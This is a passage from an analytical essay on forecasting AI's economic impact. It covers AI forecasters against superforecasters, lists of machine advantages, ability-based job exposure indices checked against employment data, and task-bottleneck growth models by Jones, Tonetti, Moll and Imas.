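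There is little evidence on elections themselves. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average Brier score of 0.086 for its forecasters across 16 races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. These figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where the race was still undecided, but the forecasters scored better whichever party won there. Sixteen races on one night are a small and correlated sample, and the comparison included no AI. The result does suggest that it was still possible to forecast more accurately than the market.

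Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far. AI has caught up with trained people, but nobody has shown that it is meaningfully better. The results would look the same at this point whether AI had plateaued at the human level or was still improving and happened to be passing it. The bots gained nearly 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026 and only one more by the summer, and that last gain could easily be noise. The comparison also isn't strictly between AI and unaided people, since de Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis.

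The blogger Scott Alexander is about 70% confident that AI forecasters will overtake professionals. His *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) puts professionals at 35 and the best AI forecasters at 30 on a scale where perfect foresight is roughly 100. He then guesses by analogy where AI might stop. An analogy with the gap between human chess champions and chess programs gives 85, and two more cautious analogies give 56 and 65. If a market gives an event a 50% chance and the event does happen, forecasters at 56, 65 and 85 would on average have given it 54%, 56% and 62%, so even his optimistic case leaves a great deal unpredictable.

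Daniel Reeves, whose research found that prediction markets barely beat simple statistical models on sport and film revenues, expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves (2026) compares most forecasting questions to predicting next month's weather. But he thinks forecasting is the exception, and that Narayanan and Kapoor wrongly treat it as the rule. He expects AI to far surpass people at most things, and considers forecasting a poor test because chance plays so large a part in it.

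Reeves seems right that a plateau would prove little. If AI forecasters stop at the human level, that will confirm a ceiling in a field with a lot of randomness, but engineers and lawyers may not work under the same limit. A large lead over human forecasters would be more informative, because it would refute Narayanan and Kapoor in a field they chose themselves.

### What a machine adds at the human level

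Forecasting also illustrates Smith's point. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander asked a commercial AI forecaster how likely it is that respiratory infections in the US will halve by 2040. It answered 7% after five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost him $8. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. If the team cost $20,000, the AI would have cut the price 2,500-fold with no gain in accuracy.

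A 2,500-fold fall in the price of forecasts need not raise their value 2,500-fold, because governments and companies could already buy forecasts on the questions that mattered most to them. Additional forecasts will mostly concern smaller matters. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. He could not repeat it, because his system had already taken most of the easy profits. Machine properties have diminishing returns too, and Smith's argument holds only if those returns fall more slowly than the returns to intelligence.

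Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think speed is irrelevant in most areas because few jobs need fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation, and for those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools. This is a fair point about reaction time, but it doesn't account for the gain in Alexander's example, where nobody needed an answer within five minutes, yet hardly anyone would have paid for one that took weeks.

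Speed can also make up for weaker judgement. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but that it now forecasts nearly as well as the best humans. He considers speed and capacity its main advantage. In half an hour it can do research that would take him a week. For one question, his company's system read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board. If he is right, part of what a forecasting benchmark measures as ability is speed and capacity for reading. Someone who forecasts from a single measure benefits from a score that already includes this advantage, but the score doesn't show what each answer cost or how many such answers an economy can afford.

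### If there is no ceiling

Smith's case for separate properties doesn't depend on the ceiling. Suppose the output of an AI service is the number of jobs it completes multiplied by their average value. If each year greater intelligence raises the average value by 5% and cheaper computing raises the number of jobs by 30%, output grows by 36.5% a year. With a ceiling, the 5% eventually falls to zero while the number of jobs keeps growing. But even without a ceiling, a forecast based on intelligence alone would miss most of the growth.

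The case for counting machine properties separately is stronger if intelligence stops improving, because a forecaster then has to look elsewhere for growth. If intelligence keeps improving, machine properties need separate lines in a forecast only when they change differently from intelligence. A very intelligent system might also be able to acquire these properties for itself, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued about superintelligence more than a decade ago.

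### Older lists of machine advantages

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. He estimated that one running ten thousand times faster than a human mind could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds anything that exists today, and it does best on problems that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

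Bostrom argued that in the long run the differences between the three forms matter less than they seem, because any one of them could develop the technology to create the others. This extends the argument about AI acquiring robots to every machine property, and it has the same weakness, because a forecast for 2030 depends on which form comes first and how long the others take.

Kaj Sotala, who researches AI risk, published a longer list in 2012. The hardware advantages he listed are faster sequential processing and more parallel processing. The self-improvement advantages are better algorithms, new mental modules and the ability to change one's own motives. The cooperation advantages are copying, perfect cooperation, better communication and the transfer of skills from one mind to another. He also counted human handicaps, such as faulty rules of thumb and reasoning distorted by social motives.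 His list already included much of what Smith attributes to computers, and he gave more attention than Smith does to cooperation between copies.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler divides intelligence into learning and competence, and objects that standard definitions of superintelligence conflate them. In his later essay *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, he observes that people call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. An expert with severe amnesia can still perform well while learning nothing. Learning and competence always go together in healthy people, but AI developers usually separate them. They train a system on experience collected from many places, test it, and then run the finished version on thousands of machines.

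Drexler's division makes Chollet's ceiling less of a limit on economic effects. A bound on learning efficiency limits how much a system can learn from a given amount of experience, but not how much experience it can have. A chess program can learn far less from each game than a child does and still beat every grandmaster, because it has played millions of games. An AI system also needs to be trained only once, whereas training ten thousand human specialists for ten years each takes a hundred thousand years of people's time.

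### Do ordinary computers already provide this?

Chollet agrees that machines have advantages in speed, working memory and recall, but he thinks people can get most of them from external tools. For example, an accountant with a spreadsheet can already look up any of a million transactions.

The accountant still has to think at human speed. Suppose a report takes forty hours, of which thirty are calculation and ten are reading, judging and writing. A computer that makes the calculation instant cuts the job to ten hours, and a computer a thousand times faster saves nothing more. An AI system that did the remaining work ten times as fast would cut the job to one hour. Professional forecasters have had search engines, databases and spreadsheets for decades, but a careful forecast still took them days or weeks.

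Narayanan and Kapoor have a better version of the objection because they count AI among people's tools. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it. Whether the speed comes from the machine alone or from a person using it makes little difference to total output, since the work gets done either way. But wages depend heavily on whether the person still adds anything. A person working with AI does not always improve the result. In Merali's experiment, people who edited strong models' drafts made them worse.

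### Is the list arbitrary?

Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence, Sotala lists about ten advantages of digital minds, Drexler divides intelligence into two parts, and Smith identifies three routes to growth. Since each writer divides machine capability differently, perhaps none of the divisions corresponds to anything real.

Part of the variation comes from the writers' different aims. Bostrom and Sotala asked how digital minds might surpass human ones, so neither gave a heading to cameras or robots, which an economist has to include. Drexler wanted to show that very capable AI need not be a single agent with a will of its own. Changeable motives matter a lot for safety, but it is hard to see why a GDP forecast would list them separately.

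Still, the objection has some force, because the properties could be divided differently. Memory could be two properties, since how much a system can consider at once may improve faster than how much it retains between jobs. Or a forecaster could merge speed, replication and much of memory into one category for computing power, since all of them use it, and keep a second category for the instruments and machines that somebody has to build and install. Economists face the same choice when they divide capital into buildings, vehicles and software. Those categories are conventions, but they are useful because the assets' prices move differently and they wear out at different rates. A forecaster can divide machine properties on the same grounds.

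## Forecasts built from lists of human abilities, and how they turned out

Forecasters can borrow a list of capabilities from psychology instead of drawing up their own. Psychologists have sorted human abilities for over a century, and O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, rates how much each occupation needs them. A list of abilities can also cover more of a job than records of AI use do. The OECD notes that Anthropic's index of how people use Claude covered only chats, and so did not aim to compare AI with the full range of human abilities used at work. The best-known early forecast built from abilities dates from 2013, so it can now be checked against what happened.

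### The arithmetic for one job

A forecaster gives each occupation a single score by multiplying AI's rating on each ability by how much the job uses that ability, then adding the results. For example, an invented occupation, roof assessor, involves climbing onto storm-damaged houses, writing a report for the insurer and persuading the owner to accept a settlement.

| Ability | Importance (1–5) | Weight | AI's rating (0–1) | Weight × rating |
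|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Climbing and handling | 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| **Exposure** | | | | **0.50** |

Each weight is the ability's importance divided by the total of 10. The forecaster repeats this for every occupation and calls the highest-scoring ones exposed, meaning that AI could change the work. The forecaster can't tell from the score whether the worker gains or loses.

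A forecaster has to guess the ratings. Someone who expected AI to write badly and put 0.3 in the top row would get an exposure of 0.26, about half as much.

A weighted average also treats abilities as perfect substitutes, meaning that strength in one makes up for weakness in another. Few jobs work like that. If AI became perfect at writing and persuasion, exposure would rise to 0.64, but somebody would still have to climb every roof.

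### Three forecasts, 2013 to 2023

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University asked which jobs computers could take over. They expected the need for perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence to limit automation, and measured these abilities with nine O*NET ratings, including finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. They and a group of machine learning researchers then labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. A statistical model fitted to the ratings and labels gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. Occupations with a probability above 70% employed 47% of US workers, and Frey and Osborne thought computers might be able to do those jobs within a decade or two.

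The 70 labels record the experts' opinion of what computers could do, or would soon be able to do. The model contains no separate rating of AI.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans made that step explicit in an index they published in 2018 and revised in 2021. The revised version starts from ten AI applications that had been improving, such as image recognition, translation and language modelling. Survey respondents judged how closely each application related to each of 52 O*NET abilities, and the index weights the results by how much each occupation uses those abilities. The index ranks occupations and doesn't estimate a share of jobs, so it has no figure to compare with 47%. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries ranked near the top, and dancers ranked last.

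Tyna Eloundou, then at OpenAI, and three colleagues rated tasks instead of abilities in 2023. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Their main measure gave a task a full mark if the model alone was enough and half a mark if the model would need extra software. They estimated that about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) adapts the method to the tasks individual British workers report doing, since two people with the same job title may do quite different tasks.

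Rating tasks instead of abilities gives a similar ranking of occupations. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) compares the Felten index with a score for exposure to language models across US occupations and finds a correlation of 0.83. Both measures also give lower scores to jobs with dull, dirty or dangerous conditions.

### The current lists

The OECD now rates AI on nine abilities, each on a five-level scale where level 5 means matching every aspect of the human ability. Its overview puts four abilities at level 3 (language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory) and five at level 2 (social interaction, problem solving, critical thinking, manipulation and robotic intelligence). The ratings are still those for November 2024, although the OECD planned an update for early 2026. They fall in a narrow range partly because the experts put what AI could already do on the lower levels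 of the scales and what it couldn't on the upper ones.

The reasons behind the ratings are more informative than the numbers. Language models barely reached level 3 in language, because they reasoned unreliably, made things up and could not learn during use. The typical manipulation system was a robot arm in a tightly controlled factory.

In 2026 the OECD turned these ratings into an exposure measure by calculating how far AI falls short of each occupation's requirements. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports the results for roughly 900 occupations. The total gap is 0.8 for office and administrative support, 2.0 for production work, 5.8 for legal work and 6.4 for community and social services. Data entry keyers and billing clerks have gaps at or near zero. Computing and mathematical jobs would join the exposed group if AI's cognitive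 abilities rose by one level. The ratings are two years old, so that rise may well have happened already. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* notes that the OECD does not intend the measure as a forecast of job losses.

The other current list is in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It breaks this into ten equally weighted abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard classification in intelligence testing.

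| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

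The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues leaves out bodily skill. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory abilities that they dropped from a list of sixteen human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their score does not directly predict automation, so an economist who reads a score of 57% as "57% of the way to replacing workers" is misusing it.

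Two of the objections to the score concern how it combines the ten abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises averaging them, because high scores on some abilities can hide a zero on another. If the ten abilities had an elasticity of substitution of one, the right combination would be a geometric mean, and GPT-5 would score zero overall because it scores zero on memory storage.

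Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights, arguing that a system that retains nothing it learns has a more basic deficit than a slow one. He suggests illustrative weights based partly on human test data. But those weights give memory storage only 7%, and applying them to the table raises GPT-5's score from 57% to about 64%. Human data seem a poor guide to how much a lack of memory storage matters, since healthy people never score zero on it.

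In August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, its 57% was still the latest score on Hendrycks and colleagues' website. Newer systems would presumably score higher, at least on reasoning. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that leading models used to score around 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. With OpenAI's own software for managing the model's memory, it scored 99.9%. The model still lost what it had learned at the end of each run, so the score for memory storage, which was zero for GPT-5, may have changed less.

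In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, estimates a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but think lasting memory needs a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models.

### Which abilities fell first

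Of the three obstacles to automation Frey and Osborne named in 2013, manipulation has held up best. Creative intelligence has held up poorly, at least for work a computer can produce as text, pictures or code. Social intelligence is harder to judge. Chatbots hold long personal conversations, but the OECD's experts kept AI's rating at level 2 because it had no body, no stable identity and little ability to read a situation.

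The probabilities for particular jobs look worse. Frey and Osborne gave heavy-truck drivers a 79% chance of automation, mathematicians about 5%, and writers and application developers about 4% each. Thirteen years later, AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, and long-distance trucking has not shrunk. The forecast did better on clerical work. It gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance, and the OECD's 2026 measure also puts them at or near a zero gap.

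Frey and Osborne's 47% was an estimate of what computers could do, and their two decades run until 2033, so 4% unemployment doesn't prove them wrong. The order in which jobs became automatable is a fairer test, and they had some of the most important cases backwards.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had described the pattern in the 1980s. He observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving, which is now called Moravec's paradox. He explained that perception and movement feel effortless because evolution refined them over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people are not very good at it. How hard a task feels to people is therefore a bad guide to how hard it is to build a machine that can do it.

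Moravec's paradox correctly implies that machines would master mathematics before truck driving, but it gets the order of some other abilities wrong. By the mid-2010s, programs could sort photographs into categories about as accurately as people, years before any program could write a decent essay. The paradox also doesn't give dates. Someone who believed it in 2013 had reason to doubt the figure for truck drivers, but no way to know that machines would master mathematics in 2026 rather than 2060.

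Training conditions explain more of the order. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests in seconds, so a developer can have a model make millions of attempts and reward the ones that succeed. Each failed attempt uses only a little computing time. A self-driving truck can't practise this way on a motorway because its mistakes can kill people, and a simulator helps only as far as it resembles the road. People have also written down an enormous amount of mathematics and code, but very little about how they can tell that a cyclist is about to swerve.

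Progress can be very quick where those conditions hold. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites software engineering benchmarks on which AI's performance rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024.

Trucking has been slow to automate partly because a better driving system also needs vehicles, sensors and permits, whereas programmers can use a better model the day it comes out. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, so "AI can't drive" no longer accurately explains why truck drivers still have jobs.

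### Exposure scores against jobs and pay

*Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, an early test of the Felten index, extended it to 23 OECD countries and found no clear relationship between exposure to AI and employment growth. But in occupations that use computers heavily, employment grew faster where exposure was higher.

The most detailed recent test is by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for many US employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, and used Eloundou's ratings to sort occupations into five groups by exposure.

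They found no widespread job loss among workers as a whole. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% lower a year earlier. The shortfall comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, since departures did not rise.

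Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive, and there are good reasons to be cautious about the cause. Employment of young workers fell by about 18 percentage points more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts that gap to 9 points, which is only weakly significant, and also accounting for interest rates and remote work cuts it to 8, which chance could explain. It isn't clear from these data whether adjusting for education makes the estimate more accurate. The adjustment removes part of the real effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, but the lower figure is closer to the truth if graduates had a bad few years for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic.

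Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, but they have lost about 30 since. The first 13 points of that loss could be a return to normal, which would leave about 17 to explain.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the government's American Community Survey, which is within the survey's margin of error.

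ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and its sample overrepresents workers in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), attributes the discrepancy mostly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised survey weights. Until the two sources' results match, the 19% figure is better applied to the kinds of firms that use ADP than to the whole country.

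The study is encouraging, though, as a test of the exposure indices. Five other measures, including versions of the Felten index, give similar results: employment of young workers is down 10–13% in the most exposed group. Sorting occupations by how much people actually use Claude for their tasks also gives similar results.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided the usage data into uses in which Claude does a task for someone and uses in which it helps a person do it. Where automating use was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% more. For workers over 50 the figure was 0.6%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Where people used Claude more as a helper, employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew slightly faster. An occupational index could not have predicted these differences between age groups, because it gives a new accountant and one with thirty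 years' experience the same score.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay trends by age or exposure, although their data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. More recent indices agree that better-paid jobs are more exposed. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds correlations of 0.27 to 0.54 between occupations' wages and their scores on AI-specific measures. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), average exposure is 0.32 to 0.37 higher in the best-paid fifth of workers than in the worst-paid fifth, depending on the scoring method. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), which starts from Moravec's paradox, also finds more exposure in better-paid jobs. Frey and Osborne had found the risk concentrated in low-paid work.

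### Where the errors came from

Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast and the Felten index both describe jobs with human ability ratings from O*NET, but the first puts low-paid work at most risk and the second puts white-collar work at the top. They differ mainly in their assumptions about AI, so misjudged AI progress explains most of the 2013 forecast's error about which jobs would be affected first. The Felten index's better ranking is partly due to hindsight, because Felten and his colleagues had eight more years of AI research to look at by 2021.

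The forecast for truck driving was also wrong partly because of how abilities were measured. Frey and Osborne measured perception and manipulation by finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces. None of these reflects how hard it is to understand a busy road, so driving looked easier to automate than it was.

Little evidence suggests that these forecasts went wrong because they split ability into parts. A forecaster with a single measure of intelligence would have had even less reason to expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before a driverless truck fleet. But a long list of abilities may add little to a short one, because much of what exposure indices measure seems to be whether people do the work at a desk. *Who Counts as Exposed?* checks exposure scores against a separate classification of physical tasks. Its benchmark index scores 0.815 at separating physical tasks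 from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Human categories cause a different kind of error, because AI's abilities don't always group the way people's do. Khoja and Hiscott describe a visual IQ test on which leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the puzzles as text instead of images. A psychologist would count both versions as tests of reasoning, but the models beat most people with text and lost to most people with images. The OECD's problem-solving scale has a similar difficulty. It reserves the upper levels for messy problems in everyday and social settings, and places technical problems in standard notation at level 2. The Riemann hypothesis is a technical problem in standard notation, so proving it would not by itself move AI up the scale.

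The lists also omit factors that helped AI progress in mathematics and coding, such as whether a computer can check the answer and whether people have written the knowledge down. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried adding the second factor. They found that young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, though the pattern is no longer significant after adjusting for education. Experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, and that result holds after the same adjustment.

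The ceiling on a human scale may matter more for economic forecasts than any of this. On Hendrycks and colleagues' list, a system that reads a thousand times faster than a person gets the same score for reading speed as one that reads at human speed. The list also leaves out replication, since people cannot copy themselves. A list of human abilities can help a forecaster estimate when AI will be able to do a person's job, but it doesn't measure how much more than one person's work the AI could then do.

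## The case for counting tasks and bottlenecks instead

A forecaster can use a list of abilities to identify jobs AI might do, but not to estimate how much more the economy would produce if AI did them. Economists usually start from tasks instead. In this approach, greater intelligence affects the economy only if machines take on more tasks or get better at the ones they already do. The tasks left to people can still limit output.

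The reasoning about the remaining tasks predates modern AI. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because rubber seals called O-rings had gone brittle in the cold, and the economist Michael Kremer later built a theory of economic development partly on that example. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) illustrates the theory with a car. Some of its parts could withstand 300 miles an hour, but its speed is limited by the parts that could not. Economists call these limiting parts weak links. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that growth depends less on what people are good at than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

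### Benjamin Jones's model of research

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, applied this reasoning to research and development in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, a laboratory has a fixed budget and a set of tasks, all of which it needs to complete. People can do every task. Machines, which include microscopes as well as AI, can do some of them, and the laboratory uses a machine wherever it costs less than a person for the same work. Three quantities describe the technology:

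- The automated share, γ, is the fraction of tasks that machines do.
- Machine productivity, M, is how much work a unit of machinery does on those tasks. It is an average in which the tasks that machines do worst count most.
- The bottleneck parameter, θ, sets how badly a slow task holds back the rest. At 1, tasks are perfect substitutes. At zero or below, failure at any one task means no progress at all.

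The bottleneck parameter is the same as the exponent ρ in the two-input production function, so a value of −1 means an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

Jones's equation 8 gives the rate of progress when the laboratory divides its budget in the best possible way. With θ at −1, it simplifies to

rate of progress = k·D ÷ [γ·√(μ/M) + (1 − γ)·√(w/H)]²

D is the budget, and k covers everything else, such as how much researchers have already discovered. A unit of machine work costs μ/M, the price of machinery divided by its productivity. A unit of human work costs w/H, the wage divided by a person's productivity. For a laboratory that uses only people, γ is zero and the rate is k·D ÷ (w/H). Dividing the general formula by this one gives the speed-up from machines:

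speed-up = 1 ÷ (γ/√C + 1 − γ)²

C is (w/H) ÷ (μ/M), or how many times more work a dollar buys from machines than from people.

| Tasks automated | Machines' cost advantage, C | Calculation | Speed-up | Machines' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5)² | 3.3 | 9% |
| 90% | 100 | 1 ÷ (0.09 + 0.1)² | 27.7 | 47% |
| 50% | unlimited | 1 ÷ (0 + 0.5)² | 4 | approaches 0 |
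| 90% | unlimited | 1 ÷ (0 + 0.1)² | 100 | approaches 0 |

If machines are already 100 times as cost-effective as people at half the tasks, making them infinitely good at those tasks speeds up progress by only about a fifth. Extending the machines to nine tenths of the tasks, without that improvement, speeds it up more than eightfold.

The ceiling is four for two reasons. When half the work costs nothing, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the other half, which doubles the number of people on each remaining task. The free tasks also stop slowing the project, which doubles progress again. In the two-input table, the ceiling at the same elasticity was only two because physical capacity was fixed and no resources could move.

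C rises when copies of an AI system become smarter, faster or cheaper, so this model combines three of the differences Smith cares about into one number.

### The marginal return to intelligence

Jones takes up Amodei's suggestion that people talk about the marginal returns to intelligence, and derives a formula for them. In the short run, a 1% rise in machine productivity speeds up progress by *s*%, where *s* is the fraction of research spending that goes to machines. For example, if machines take 9% of a laboratory's budget and their work becomes 1% cheaper, the laboratory saves 0.09% of its budget and can buy that much more research.

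The return on improving machines falls as they get better, because they do the same work for less money and their share of spending shrinks. With half the tasks automated, doubling the cost advantage from 100 to 200 raises the speed-up only from 3.3 to 3.5. Even at a cost advantage of 100, people receive 91% of the budget, although machines do half the tasks. This approach therefore predicts high pay for people who do tasks machines can't, at least while such tasks remain. It also implies that a developer can't judge its model's economic value by how impressive the model is.

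Labour accounts for about two thirds of real research spending, which leaves at most a third for machines. Jones calculates that unlimited productivity on all the non-labour tasks would speed up research 2.25 times. But those tasks also need buildings, particle accelerators and electricity. If AI could do only half of them, research would speed up 1.44 times. That would raise annual productivity growth from 1.8% to about 2.6%. This is far short of explosive growth, but it would multiply living standards roughly fiftyfold over 150 years.

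To speed up research tenfold, AI has to take over tasks that people do now. Jones illustrates this with a field where machines already do half the tasks and account for a third of the spending. However intelligent it was, AI would have to take over about half of the remaining human tasks to make a tenfold speed-up possible. If it took over 80% of them, machines would need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now. Amodei's millions of fast geniuses would therefore transform a field only if most of its work could be done on a computer.

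Jones expected enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and possibly modest ones in drug development and particle physics. He wrote this more than a year before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and his forecast fits the contrast in 2026 between AI's results in mathematics and the economic statistics. This is a weak test, though, because anyone who separated mathematics from physical work would have predicted much the same.

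The value of −1 for the bottleneck parameter comes mainly from a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated the parameter in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found that it was negative in all of them and about −1 in the median field. But they measured how research teams' results varied with the people in them, so applying the figure to machines is an extrapolation. Jones also argues informally that although his computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, economists don't understand the economy millions of times faster than before.

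The ceiling depends heavily on the exact value. At −0.5, the ceiling is 8 instead of 4 when half the tasks are automated, and 1,000 instead of 100 when nine tenths are.

Faster research in one field also doesn't lead directly to growth. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck" because slow tasks hold back each field, and the fields that advance slowly hold back the whole economy.

### Weak links in the whole economy

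Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford University apply the same reasoning to the US economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), a draft whose figures they call preliminary. They use an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, which makes bottlenecks tighter than in Benjamin Jones's example. They first ask what would happen if machines did some group of tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

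(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where *s* is the share of GDP that pays for those tasks and σ is the elasticity. Software is about 2% of GDP, so infinitely good software would add 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and less than 1% at 0.3. They assume that cognitive labour earns a third of GDP. Automating all of it perfectly would add about 19% at an elasticity of 0.3 (the draft gives 18%), 50% at 0.5 and 238% at 0.75.

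These numbers are low because holding everything else fixed leaves the displaced office workers idle. If they could all move to the remaining tasks and be as productive there, the input to those tasks would rise by half. At an elasticity of 0.3, the gain would then be about 78% instead of 19%. Office workers can't all become nurses and electricians right away, so 19% is closer to the immediate effect and 78% to what might follow after many years of retraining.

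Jones and Tonetti estimate that, between 1950 and 2023, machines' productivity at the tasks they did rose at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. These improvements mattered mainly because firms kept automating new tasks. If they had stopped doing so in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) would have disappeared.

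Jones and Tonetti measured how many tasks firms had automated by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate the fraction automated in each period. When they halved the resulting rate of automation as a check, the minimum gap between machines and people fell from 3.6 points to 0.1, so their historical result depends heavily on the chatbot's estimates. Their evidence on computers doesn't rely on those estimates. Computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even as computing power grew enormously, as an elasticity below one implies.

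They then simulate the future with a model in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Charles Jones raised the 10% figure to 13% in slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Weak links alone therefore don't rule out double-digit growth. But the fast simulation starts with growth above 4% in 2020, and US output grew much more slowly than that in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

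Long-run growth depends almost entirely on whether machines can eventually do the last few tasks. If machines did 95% of tasks infinitely well but could never do the other 5%, output would rise to about 3.6 times its former level. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the tasks they still do, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. If machines could eventually do everything, growth would explode. In the simulation that continues the historical pattern, these two futures look the same for about 75 years, so forecasters can't use current data to tell which one to expect.

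### The argument against double-digit growth

In September 2026 the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas published *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* on Imas's Substack. They consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline assumptions imply growth of 4–5% a year, but they don't present this as a forecast.

Part of their case is arithmetic. An economy that grows by 16.6% a year is ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. Someone who predicts lasting double-digit growth therefore has to explain what people would produce and buy at such incomes, and how it would all get built. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but it doesn't rule out a short burst of fast growth from a one-time rise in the level of output.

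Moll and Imas's baseline of 4–5% annual growth is high by historical standards. At that rate, income is 1.8 to 2.1 times as high after 15 years, compared with 1.35 times at the 2% that the US has averaged since 1870. Their baseline is also above the range in a RAND paper by Sytsma (2025), *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, which cites estimates that AI will add 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth through 2040. Business leaders' expectations are closer to theirs. The Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 executives by the economist Nick Bloom and colleagues. The survey found that AI had had little effect on productivity in the previous three years, but that executives expected it to double productivity growth over the next three. Executives know their own firms, but they have no record of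 forecasting the effects of a technology like this one.

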